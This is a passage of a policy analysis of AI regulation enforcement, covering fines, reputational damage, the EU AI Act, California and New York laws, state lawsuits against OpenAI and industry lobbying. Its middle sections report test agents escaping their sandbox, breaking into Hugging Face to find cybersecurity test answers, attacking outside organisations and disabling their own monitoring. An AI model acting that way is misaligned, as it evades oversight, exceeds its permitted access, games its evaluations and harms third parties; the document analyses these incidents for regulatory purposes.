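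The results for regulatory policy, which includes inspections, depended on how researchers measured it. Eight comparisons between groups of companies showed a large deterrent effect, while 18 correlations showed none. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) later found that regulatory policy was the only single approach with a significant effect on companies, though the effect was again inconsistent. The research organisation 3ie has high confidence in the review by Simpson and colleagues and low confidence in *What Works?*.

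These averages combine very different offences, and many of the underlying studies are weak. For example, regulators often punish the companies that break the most rules, which can make punishment look useless or even harmful. Studies that follow one industry over time are more informative and have more encouraging results.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their water pollution every month, so the researchers could see how compliance changed after a fine. An additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, presumably because they learned the regulator was serious. An additional inspection had a much smaller effect, and formal warnings and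 orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

This is good news for the AI Office, since every frontier developer would hear about the Office's first fine. But the mills' regulators already received monthly measurements and inspected each mill about once a year, so the mills mainly learned from a fine that a violation the regulator knew about could be expensive. If an AI developer thinks nobody will discover a skipped test, a fine for a late report may only lead it to send its reports on time.

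The paper-mill study also relied on the mills' own reports. Some mills might have responded to fines by hiding pollution, but Shimshack and Ward found no sign that reported compliance changed when an inspector was present. Employees could go to prison for deliberately filing false reports, which gave them a strong personal reason to be honest.

Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the research in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* and found that environmental enforcement significantly reduces emissions as well as violations. Researchers have no comparable measure of how much an AI developer's testing reduces danger.

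### Does bad publicity make up for a small fine?

A fine can cost a company much more than the sum it pays, because customers and investors may lose trust. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) measured this loss using the share prices of companies that British financial regulators had punished. At the time, the regulators normally announced nothing until a case was over, so investors learned about the misconduct and the penalty together. The study covered 40 announcements from 2001 to January 2011, after excluding cases with earlier leaks or other complications. It treated any fall in a company's value beyond the fine and compensation as damage to its reputation.

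That damage averaged nearly nine times the fine. It didn't depend on the size of the fine, so a $1 million penalty in California could hurt a developer badly if the facts behind it were alarming. Another study, *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that companies that misstated their accounts lost over 7.5 times as much in reputation as in legal penalties.

Unfortunately for AI regulators, the British effect appeared only when a company had harmed its own customers or investors, and share prices didn't react to harm done to outsiders. Studies of pollution found the same pattern. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' shares fell, but by roughly the amount of the legal penalties. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again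 found no significant loss of reputation.

Most victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would also be outsiders, so a developer that skips a test for biological risks may lose few customers, although one that markets itself to businesses as the safe choice has more to lose. Fear of a damaged reputation probably deters developers more when a chatbot could harm its users or a model could leak a client's data. The British study also found smaller losses at larger companies, which is another reason not to rely on publicity to discipline the richest developers.

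### Sanctions that do not depend on a company's wealth

The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stronger regulation, argues that many technology companies can treat federal penalties as "little more than a budget line". Several other sanctions are harder to budget for.

**Market withdrawal** costs more the more successful the product is. If the invented developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a ban there would cost it $200 million in revenue in less than two weeks. The AI Act lets the Commission request a withdrawal, and the July 2026 implementing regulation lets it order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission needs only initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Act doesn't expressly allow such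 measures, so a developer might argue that the Commission has given itself too much power.

A threat to withdraw a model from the market is hard to believe once millions of people use it. Hospitals, schools and small businesses that had done nothing wrong would lose a tool they use, and they would blame the Commission. A developer that expects the Commission to back down has little reason to fear the threat. The Commission could more credibly threaten to block a new model before anyone depends on it, or to restrict one dangerous capability. Britain's financial regulator uses a similar compromise when it stops some firms from taking on new clients, and the International Compliance Association's *Lessons from recent regulatory enforcements* describes such restrictions as harder for firms to deal with than a fine.

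**Injunctions** are more credible because a judge can tailor them to the breach. An order to run a missing test before the next release binds a trillion-dollar company as much as a small one, and a company that disobeys risks being held in contempt of court. But the order has to be specific enough for a judge to recognise disobedience.

**Disgorgement** makes a company give up its profits from breaking the law, so the amount grows with the gain. It cannot deter by itself unless punishment is certain, because a company that gains $200 million and at worst has to return it still comes out ahead on average. Added to the EU fine in the worked example, disgorgement would lower the chance of paying needed for deterrence from 39% to 32%. But a court would struggle to determine how much of a model's revenue came from skipping one test. The FTC also lost its main way of getting such orders in 2021,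 when the Supreme Court ruled that the law it had relied on allowed only injunctions.

**Personal liability** penalizes the people who make the decision. Shareholders bear most of the cost of a company's fine, while the executive who approved an early release may already have collected a bonus. The penalty sections of SB 53 and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models target companies, not their managers. The US Food and Drug Administration can also ban individuals from the drug industry, for example for falsifying clinical records. Even a very wealthy executive would have reason to fear a comparable ban for faking AI safety results.

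But prosecutors would have to prove what an executive knew, and executives who fear prosecution may avoid asking awkward questions. Capable people might also refuse to run safety teams if they could be punished for an honest mistake. Liability for knowingly signing a false statement avoids much of this problem, because executives who tell the truth are not liable.

### Can a penalty be too large?

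In Becker's model, a poorly funded agency can use very large fines to make up for having few investigators. If companies are indifferent to risk, the agency can double the fine, halve the chance of catching them, and deter them equally well. But Becker also notes that judges and juries may hesitate to convict when the punishment seems too harsh. A rich company will also fight harder against a larger fine. If doubling the fine halves the chance that the fine survives an appeal, the expected penalty stays the same and any payment comes later.

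Very large fines can also make companies too cautious. Economists usually recommend a fine of about the harm divided by the chance of paying it, so a breach that causes $100 million of harm and is fined one time in four should carry a $400 million fine. If the fine were much larger, a developer might keep useful products out of Europe or spend months on tests that don't reduce danger. This is a good argument against huge fines for vague or minor duties, but a weaker one for catastrophic risks. No company could pay for the deaths of a million people, so a developer that counts only its own possible losses will be too careless. The new laws sensibly penalise companies for missing precautions instead of waiting for harm to occur.

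The risk of concealment is more troubling, because regulators depend on developers to report their own incidents. Suppose reporting an incident would expose a breach and lead to a $50 million fine, while hiding it carries a 10% chance of discovery. The total penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $500 million for reporting to be cheaper on average. Regulators can make reporting the cheaper choice by reducing fines for companies that report promptly and punishing concealment severely. The Commission has room to do both under its 3% ceiling, but in California, failing to report an incident adds at most $1 million per violation to a company's penalties.

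## What do the first enforcement actions against AI companies show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which draws on the state's legal filing, reports that the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They also accessed five customer datasets.

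According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. More incidents came to light in the autumn. In November, several nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which lists unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

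These break-ins led to the EU's and California's main cases against frontier developers.

### The EU's questions

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in. On 24 August, it sent its first information requests to only some developers of the most advanced models, because the Commission was already in close contact with others. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and how developers monitor a model's use after release. The Office also sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data.

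In October, the Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient. The Commission also convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss of control, according to its *AI scientific panel* page. In November, the Commission asked both companies for more detail on the incidents and asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes.

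Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. But on 6 December, Stanciuc quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

After four months with its new powers, the AI Office has asked a lot of questions but opened no formal case. That isn't unusually slow for the Commission. At the pace of its fines under the two platform laws, a decision on OpenAI or Anthropic would come between early 2028 and spring 2029.

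A company can also delay the Commission a little, at low risk, by ignoring its first request. According to Euractiv, the Commission must send a second request before it can fine the company for not answering.

### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models. According to Constantin, lawyers therefore argued in October that the Act does not apply.

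The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as something a developer does on purpose to collect data on how a system performs its intended task. An agent that breaks into a real company is plainly operating outside the laboratory, but neither developer meant its agents to attack anyone, so the break-ins may not meet that definition. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, an analysis of medical AI, also finds the line between laboratory and real-world testing blurred in that field, and warns that developers could exploit this, for example by adding live data to a simulation.

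A separate exemption for scientific research is less likely to help the companies, because it covers only models that exist solely for research. A developer testing a model it hopes to sell would struggle to meet that condition.

The Commission probably has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission counts loss of control and cyber offence among the risks these providers must address. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, in which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

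But a court would still have to reconcile Article 55 with the Act's exclusion for testing before release. The Commission could avoid part of this problem by building its case on a model that is already released. Its July 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so the risk assessment might have to cover tests on new versions. This approach would not work if the experimental model came from an entirely separate training run.

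OpenAI could also argue that it can't be fined for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened in July, when the duties already applied but the Act's provision on fines did not. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI's risk assessment was still inadequate after 2 August.

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, Euractiv reports. The notification is some evidence that the Act has a bearing on testing, although a careful company might notify an authority without conceding that it had to.

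If the lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap, because an authority would have no power over a model until its release. Developers often test unreleased models with fewer safeguards, and the model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased at the time. California's SB 53 is a little better, since its risk summaries cover models that large developers use only internally.

### A complaint under SB 53

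In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high". Its safety framework called for safeguards against such a model deceiving its developers or undermining safety work. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could.

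A judge would have to decide who is right by interpreting a sentence that OpenAI wrote about its own obligations. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity for future models by amending the framework, if it published the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

The Midas Project found the alleged breach with very few people and no subpoena, by comparing documents that OpenAI had published. Even so, by early December the attorney general had not publicly brought a case over the complaint. He may have thought the complaint too weak, or the possible penalty too small to justify a long fight over wording.

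The Hugging Face attack five months later shows that the Midas Project was worried about a real danger. It does not prove that the group was right, because the attack involved different, experimental models, and the legal question in February was what OpenAI's framework required, not whether more safeguards would have been wise.

### California's lawsuit

In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), the state was also monitoring the rest of the industry. Bonta served a subpoena, a compulsory demand for evidence, on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than four months after the company announced the break-in.

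California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. He also claims that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

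The lawsuit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta does not invoke SB 53 in the complaint's caption or introduction. SB 53 could still play a part, because a claim of "unlawful" business practice can rest on a breach of another statute, but the penalties he seeks come from the Unfair Competition Law.

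SB 53 would have been hard to apply. Nobody has reported that the agents killed or injured anyone, so the incident probably does not meet the law's definition of loss of control. The state could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but it would also have to show that the deception materially raised catastrophic risk. The most likely claim under SB 53 is that OpenAI did not follow its published framework. Bonta already makes a similar allegation, that the company failed to comply with "its own internal policies".

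The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also seeks restitution, OpenAI's profits from the violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its company, OpenAI Group.

The total penalty would depend on what a judge counted as a violation. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, according to the state, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a judge counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalties would come to $400,000. If a judge instead counted each Californian whom OpenAI had misled about its safety practices, and there were a million of them (an invented figure), the maximum would be $5 billion.

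The gap between 80 and 27 does not prove a breach by itself, though it looks bad. Incident reports under SB 53 go to the state, not to the public, and some of the other 53 or more may have been trivial. The gap matters more if OpenAI gave the public the impression that 27 was the full number.

Bonta and OpenAI also disagree about how far the company has cooperated. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to the state's subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also objected that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to stronger safeguards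 and to the technical and independent reports on the incident, including one by the evaluator METR.

The nuisance claim may be the harder of the two to win, because OpenAI can argue that an attack on Hugging Face, a single private company, did not interfere with a right of the whole community. Bonta answers that the same kind of agent could attack any computer connected to the internet. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable its monitoring, which would help him show that the danger is not over.

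Nuisance claims can be powerful but very slow. Local governments in California sued makers of lead paint in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. If Bonta asked for a preliminary injunction and showed that he was likely to win, a judge could order OpenAI to improve its testing much sooner.

### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before any of the publicised break-ins, over what ChatGPT told users. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes two of the lawsuit's examples. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide after long conversations with the chatbot, and the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University allegedly used ChatGPT. Florida had also opened a criminal investigation in April.

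The lawsuit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability (which does not require proof of carelessness), fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, plus damages, an injunction and OpenAI's profits from the conduct.

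Florida is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The state's Attorney General accuses him of reckless and wilful conduct. Such a claim could deter an executive who would not worry much about a fine on the company. But Florida will have to tie Altman's own decisions to the harm, which is harder than showing that the product was unsafe.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others, Boone reports. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Ten states, including California, are now suing the company.

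The ten plaintiff states could offset some of their disadvantage in money by sharing experts and evidence. OpenAI would also have trouble settling with one state on terms it could not also offer the other nine.

### Why the states chose consumer law

Most states had little else to use, because frontier AI laws are rare and concern catastrophes, not harm to one teenager.

Consumer law also offers injunctions and restitution. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the state's Unfair Competition Law as intentionally broad so that it can reach new forms of misconduct as well as familiar ones. Under a law this broad, a prosecutor does not need to fit an escaped AI agent into a definition written before such agents existed.

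Old laws are also harder to challenge in court. In December 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose their training data. xAI called the law "trade-secrets-destroying", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A company can try to have a new AI statute struck down before anyone enforces it, but it has little hope of doing that to a general ban on deceiving customers.

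However, these cases may settle little about the new AI duties. If California wins, other developers will learn that they must not mislead the public about how they test models, but not how detailed a safety framework has to be or what counts as following it. Unless SB 53 claims are added to the case, a court will have to decide those questions the first time an attorney general sues under that law.

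### Two earlier cases

California used a quicker method against xAI in January 2026, after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of women and children without their consent. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later. This took days instead of months, but the letter was only a warning, because a company can ignore one without disobeying a court.

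xAI had announced new restrictions on Grok's image editing shortly before the letter arrived. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, and Britain's Ofcom was investigating. Pressure from authorities seems to have worked, then, but it's hard to credit the letter with much of the result.

Italy's case is the oldest of these and the only one to have gone from investigation to fine to court judgment. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT, mainly because OpenAI used personal data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check, giving users more information about their data, and letting them object to its use for training.

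The block changed the product within a month, but the authority's fine took much longer. In December 2024 the authority ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the relevant period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Unless Italy's highest court revives it, the authority will collect nothing after three years of work.

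The Italian case arose under the GDPR, so it is weak evidence about how judges will treat the AI Act. But it fits the pattern of the Google cookie banner and TikTok Lite cases, where a specific demand with a deadline worked faster than a fine.

| Case | Legal basis | First public step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not finished** | | | |
| European Commission: OpenAI and Anthropic | AI Act | Information requests, October 2026 | No formal investigation yet |
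| Midas Project complaint about OpenAI | SB 53 | February 2026 | No public case by the attorney general |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Consumer protection, negligence, nuisance and others | Criminal investigation, April 2026; lawsuit, June 2026 | No judgment |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Mainly consumer protection | October 2026 | No judgment |
| California v. OpenAI | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Investigation, September 2026; lawsuit, November 2026 | No judgment |
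| California: xAI | Laws on sexual images, unfair competition | Investigation and letter, January 2026 | No court order |
| **Finished, unless a higher court reopens it** | | | |
| Italy: OpenAI | GDPR | Temporary block, March 2023 | Court annulled the €15 million fine |

None of the authorities in these cases has yet collected a penalty. Most of the cases are less than a year old, so this is weak evidence about who will win. The states have moved quickly so far, but the stages after filing a lawsuit take longer.

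### How much the authorities learned from the companies

No authority appears to have discovered any of the summer's main incidents. Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack, OpenAI told the public, and Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins. OpenAI also provided the figure of more than 80 incidents, but only after the attorney general had begun to investigate. An attorney general can therefore get useful information from a reluctant company, even without the AI Office's power to inspect a model.

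Bonta built much of the complaint from material OpenAI had published. He cites the company's disclosure about agents disabling their monitoring and a November research report that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Such reports are valuable to other developers and the public. If they mainly lead to lawsuits, company lawyers will advise researchers to write fewer of them.

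A reasonable answer to this worry is that a company can avoid Bonta's strongest charge by disclosing more, because that charge rests on the difference between what OpenAI told investigators and what it told everyone else.

But a developer has to look for incidents before it can disclose them. After the Hugging Face attack, several frontier companies were reportedly investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of possible losses of control, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund. A company that kept poor logs of its agents' activity would have found far fewer, and might look safer to a regulator that counts reports. To avoid rewarding such a company, authorities would have to check how well each developer monitors its agents, including developers that have reported nothing.

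## Will governments back their regulators under pressure?

In December 2025, the FTC cancelled a year-old order that barred Rytr, a small company, from selling an AI tool for writing customer reviews. The agency had issued the order because it thought the tool helped people post fake reviews. It cancelled the order because the White House had told it to review past cases and set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The decision may have been right, and Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the FTC by then, had voted against the case from the start. But a bigger budget would not have changed it, because keeping the order would have cost the agency almost nothing.

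A small agency can be bold. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, when most of Europe's regulators had barely begun to look at it. An agency may bring few cases because it lacks engineers or because it has orders to hold back. Outsiders may not be able to tell which, but more money helps only if the agency lacks engineers.

### Lobbying, elections and jobs

A company that wants a gentler regulator can try to influence the politicians who write the regulator's laws, set its budget and appoint its leaders. American lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier (Project On Government Oversight, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*).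 Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), about 15 minutes of its revenue.

Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists in Washington, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*, while the EU's AI Office has about 72 people enforcing the AI Act, though Alphabet's lobbyists work on many subjects besides AI.

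Duffy (2026) reports in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* that the German and Irish governments have supported a campaign by technology companies that threatens to hollow out EU data protection law. Ireland's own regulator has to enforce that law against the same companies.

The AI industry spends much more on elections than on lobbying. AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 midterms, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That is more than three times the AI Office's reported funding. Much of the donated money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

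The AI industry's super PACs disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Their biggest fight was over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the result can't be read as a defeat for regulation because the winner also campaigned on AI safety.

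It isn't clear how much influence AI super PACs bought with the $79 million they spent across 68 congressional seats. Most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A donor who backs a candidate who is sure to win probably wants a friendly hearing afterwards. The threat of spending may also matter more than the spending itself, since a state legislator who watched the Bores race might hesitate to sponsor a similar bill.

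Political will is also a problem in campaign-finance enforcement. The Campaign Legal Center complained in May that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies to hide which contractors it was paying. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) explains that the Federal Election Commission can't rule on the complaint because it has too few commissioners for a quorum. Its staff could investigate but couldn't bring a case. The president and the Senate are responsible for filling the vacancies.

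Movement between industry and government jobs is another source of influence. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was advising President Trump on AI when Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Regulators who hope to work for an AI company have a reason to go easy on it, but they may instead want to show how formidable they are. The accounting researcher Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending companies had, on average, enforced the law more aggressively. The AI Office could hardly refuse to hire from industry anyway, because most of the relevant engineers work there.

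### Weakening the duties in advance

The best evidence that industry pressure weakened an AI law comes from California's legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists 13 ways lawmakers had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Under the original maximum, penalties for 20 violations, rather than 200, would have matched the gain in the earlier worked example.

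Lawmakers also limited some categories of reportable incident to cases in which somebody was actually hurt. That change is a large part of why SB 53 fits the Hugging Face attack so badly.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and others wanted amendments. Anthropic supported it. The committee's analysis doesn't link each change to a particular opponent. It describes the bill as a way to carry out the recommendations of an expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. Lawmakers had reason to fear another veto, so they may realistically have had to choose between a weak law and none.

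In New York the evidence is more circumstantial. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December, Governor Hochul and legislators agreed to cut both figures by 90%, and the lower figures became final in March 2026. At the maximum penalties, matching the same gain would now take 68 violations instead of eight. Technology companies had opposed the bill, and Leading the Future had announced its campaign against Bores a month before the agreement.

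Hochul publicly explained the rewrite by saying that New York and California should have a common standard. That is sensible, since a developer can follow one set of rules more easily than two. The rewrite also left New York with some advantages over California, including faster incident reports and a dedicated office. Industry pressure probably helped weaken the act, but nobody in New York has documented the link as plainly as California's committee did.

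The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed duties and widened the AI Office's role. The main rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into products start on 2 August 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the original start date, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

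In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, then proposed a delay four months later. Its official reason was that Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that businesses were worried about the missing standards. The Commission also wanted to make Europe more competitive by reducing regulation.

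Both explanations are probably true. The missing standards were a real problem, but the Commission chose a general postponement when it could have offered narrower relief. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) found that large companies and those with US links had too much influence over another EU Omnibus, on sustainability rules, through closed-door consultations. This makes similar influence on the AI package more plausible but doesn't prove it.

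Frontier developers gained little from the delay in the Omnibus because, as ComplexDiscovery points out, the AI Office still received its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on schedule. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry found the wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

### Washington against the states

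On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered the worst. States with laws on that list could lose some money from a $42 billion broadband programme. Trump's stated reason was that 50 different sets of rules would hold back American companies, especially start-ups, in competing with China.

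An executive order can't repeal a state law. Overriding a state law, known as preemption, generally takes an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation, and a court decides whether the federal and state laws conflict. But the threat of federal action can deter states without a ruling. In February 2026, the White House told legislators in Republican-led Utah that it opposed their AI transparency bill, and the bill failed. In April, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already postponed once. New York still went ahead with its RAISE Act, and Governor Hochul announced the agreement about a week after Trump's order.

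Congress has repeatedly failed to agree on preemption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports. Newer proposals offer something in exchange:

- A draft House bill from June 2026, by a Republican and a Democrat, would preempt state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
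- A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.

The Senate draft would give the federal government a power that no state has under its frontier AI law, but it would also make enforcement depend much more on the will of one administration. At present, a company that persuades the White House to leave it alone still has to worry about the attorneys general of California, New York and Florida. The EU already has the weakness of relying on one enforcer, because only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

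Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for Senate majority leader, wants compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). Senator John Hickenlooper had asked both candidates for a "day-one plan" on AI regulation. Hickenlooper (2026) also wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would still usually need four Republican votes to get a bill past a filibuster and 11 to override a veto.

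Any bill must therefore be acceptable to Trump or to many Republicans. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this as an opening for light-touch rules. The same requirement could just as easily produce deadlock, which would leave the state laws in place.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a federal AI Safety Board. Grube (2026) reports in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* that Schatz wants Congress to create safety rules before something "horrifying" happens. A dedicated board could focus on AI in a way the FTC can't, but it would also need protection from the White House.

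Legal limits on removing regulators can be weak protection, as the FTC shows. Congress made the FTC an independent agency and let presidents remove its commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Trump removed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any such reason, and the Supreme Court allowed one of the removals to take effect while it considered the case. He had also ordered independent agencies to submit major regulations to the White House for review. If a president can remove the members of an AI Safety Board as easily, fixed terms will not stop the White House from telling the board which companies to leave alone.

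### American pressure on Brussels

The US government has used trade to push the EU to treat American technology companies more gently. In September 2025, the European Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising technology when the EU's trade commissioner reportedly objected, because the EU was waiting for Washington to cut tariffs on cars. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response.

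In November 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, called this blackmail. Less than two weeks later, the Commission fined X anyway. The US then threatened restrictions on European companies, naming SAP, Spotify and Mistral AI among others. It also barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act.

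American threats have not stopped the Commission from enforcing its platform laws. It has kept insisting that Europe makes its own laws, and it fined Google another €890 million in July 2026 with new US tariffs looming. The threats may still have influenced the size of its fines. The €890 million was roughly 2.5% of the maximum for a company of Alphabet's size, although the Commission seldom fines anyone close to the maximum.

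Pressure is harder to detect before a case becomes public. If the Commission quietly decides not to open an investigation, outsiders can't tell whether it was afraid of tariffs or had weak evidence. A decision not to pursue OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's break-ins would raise this question.

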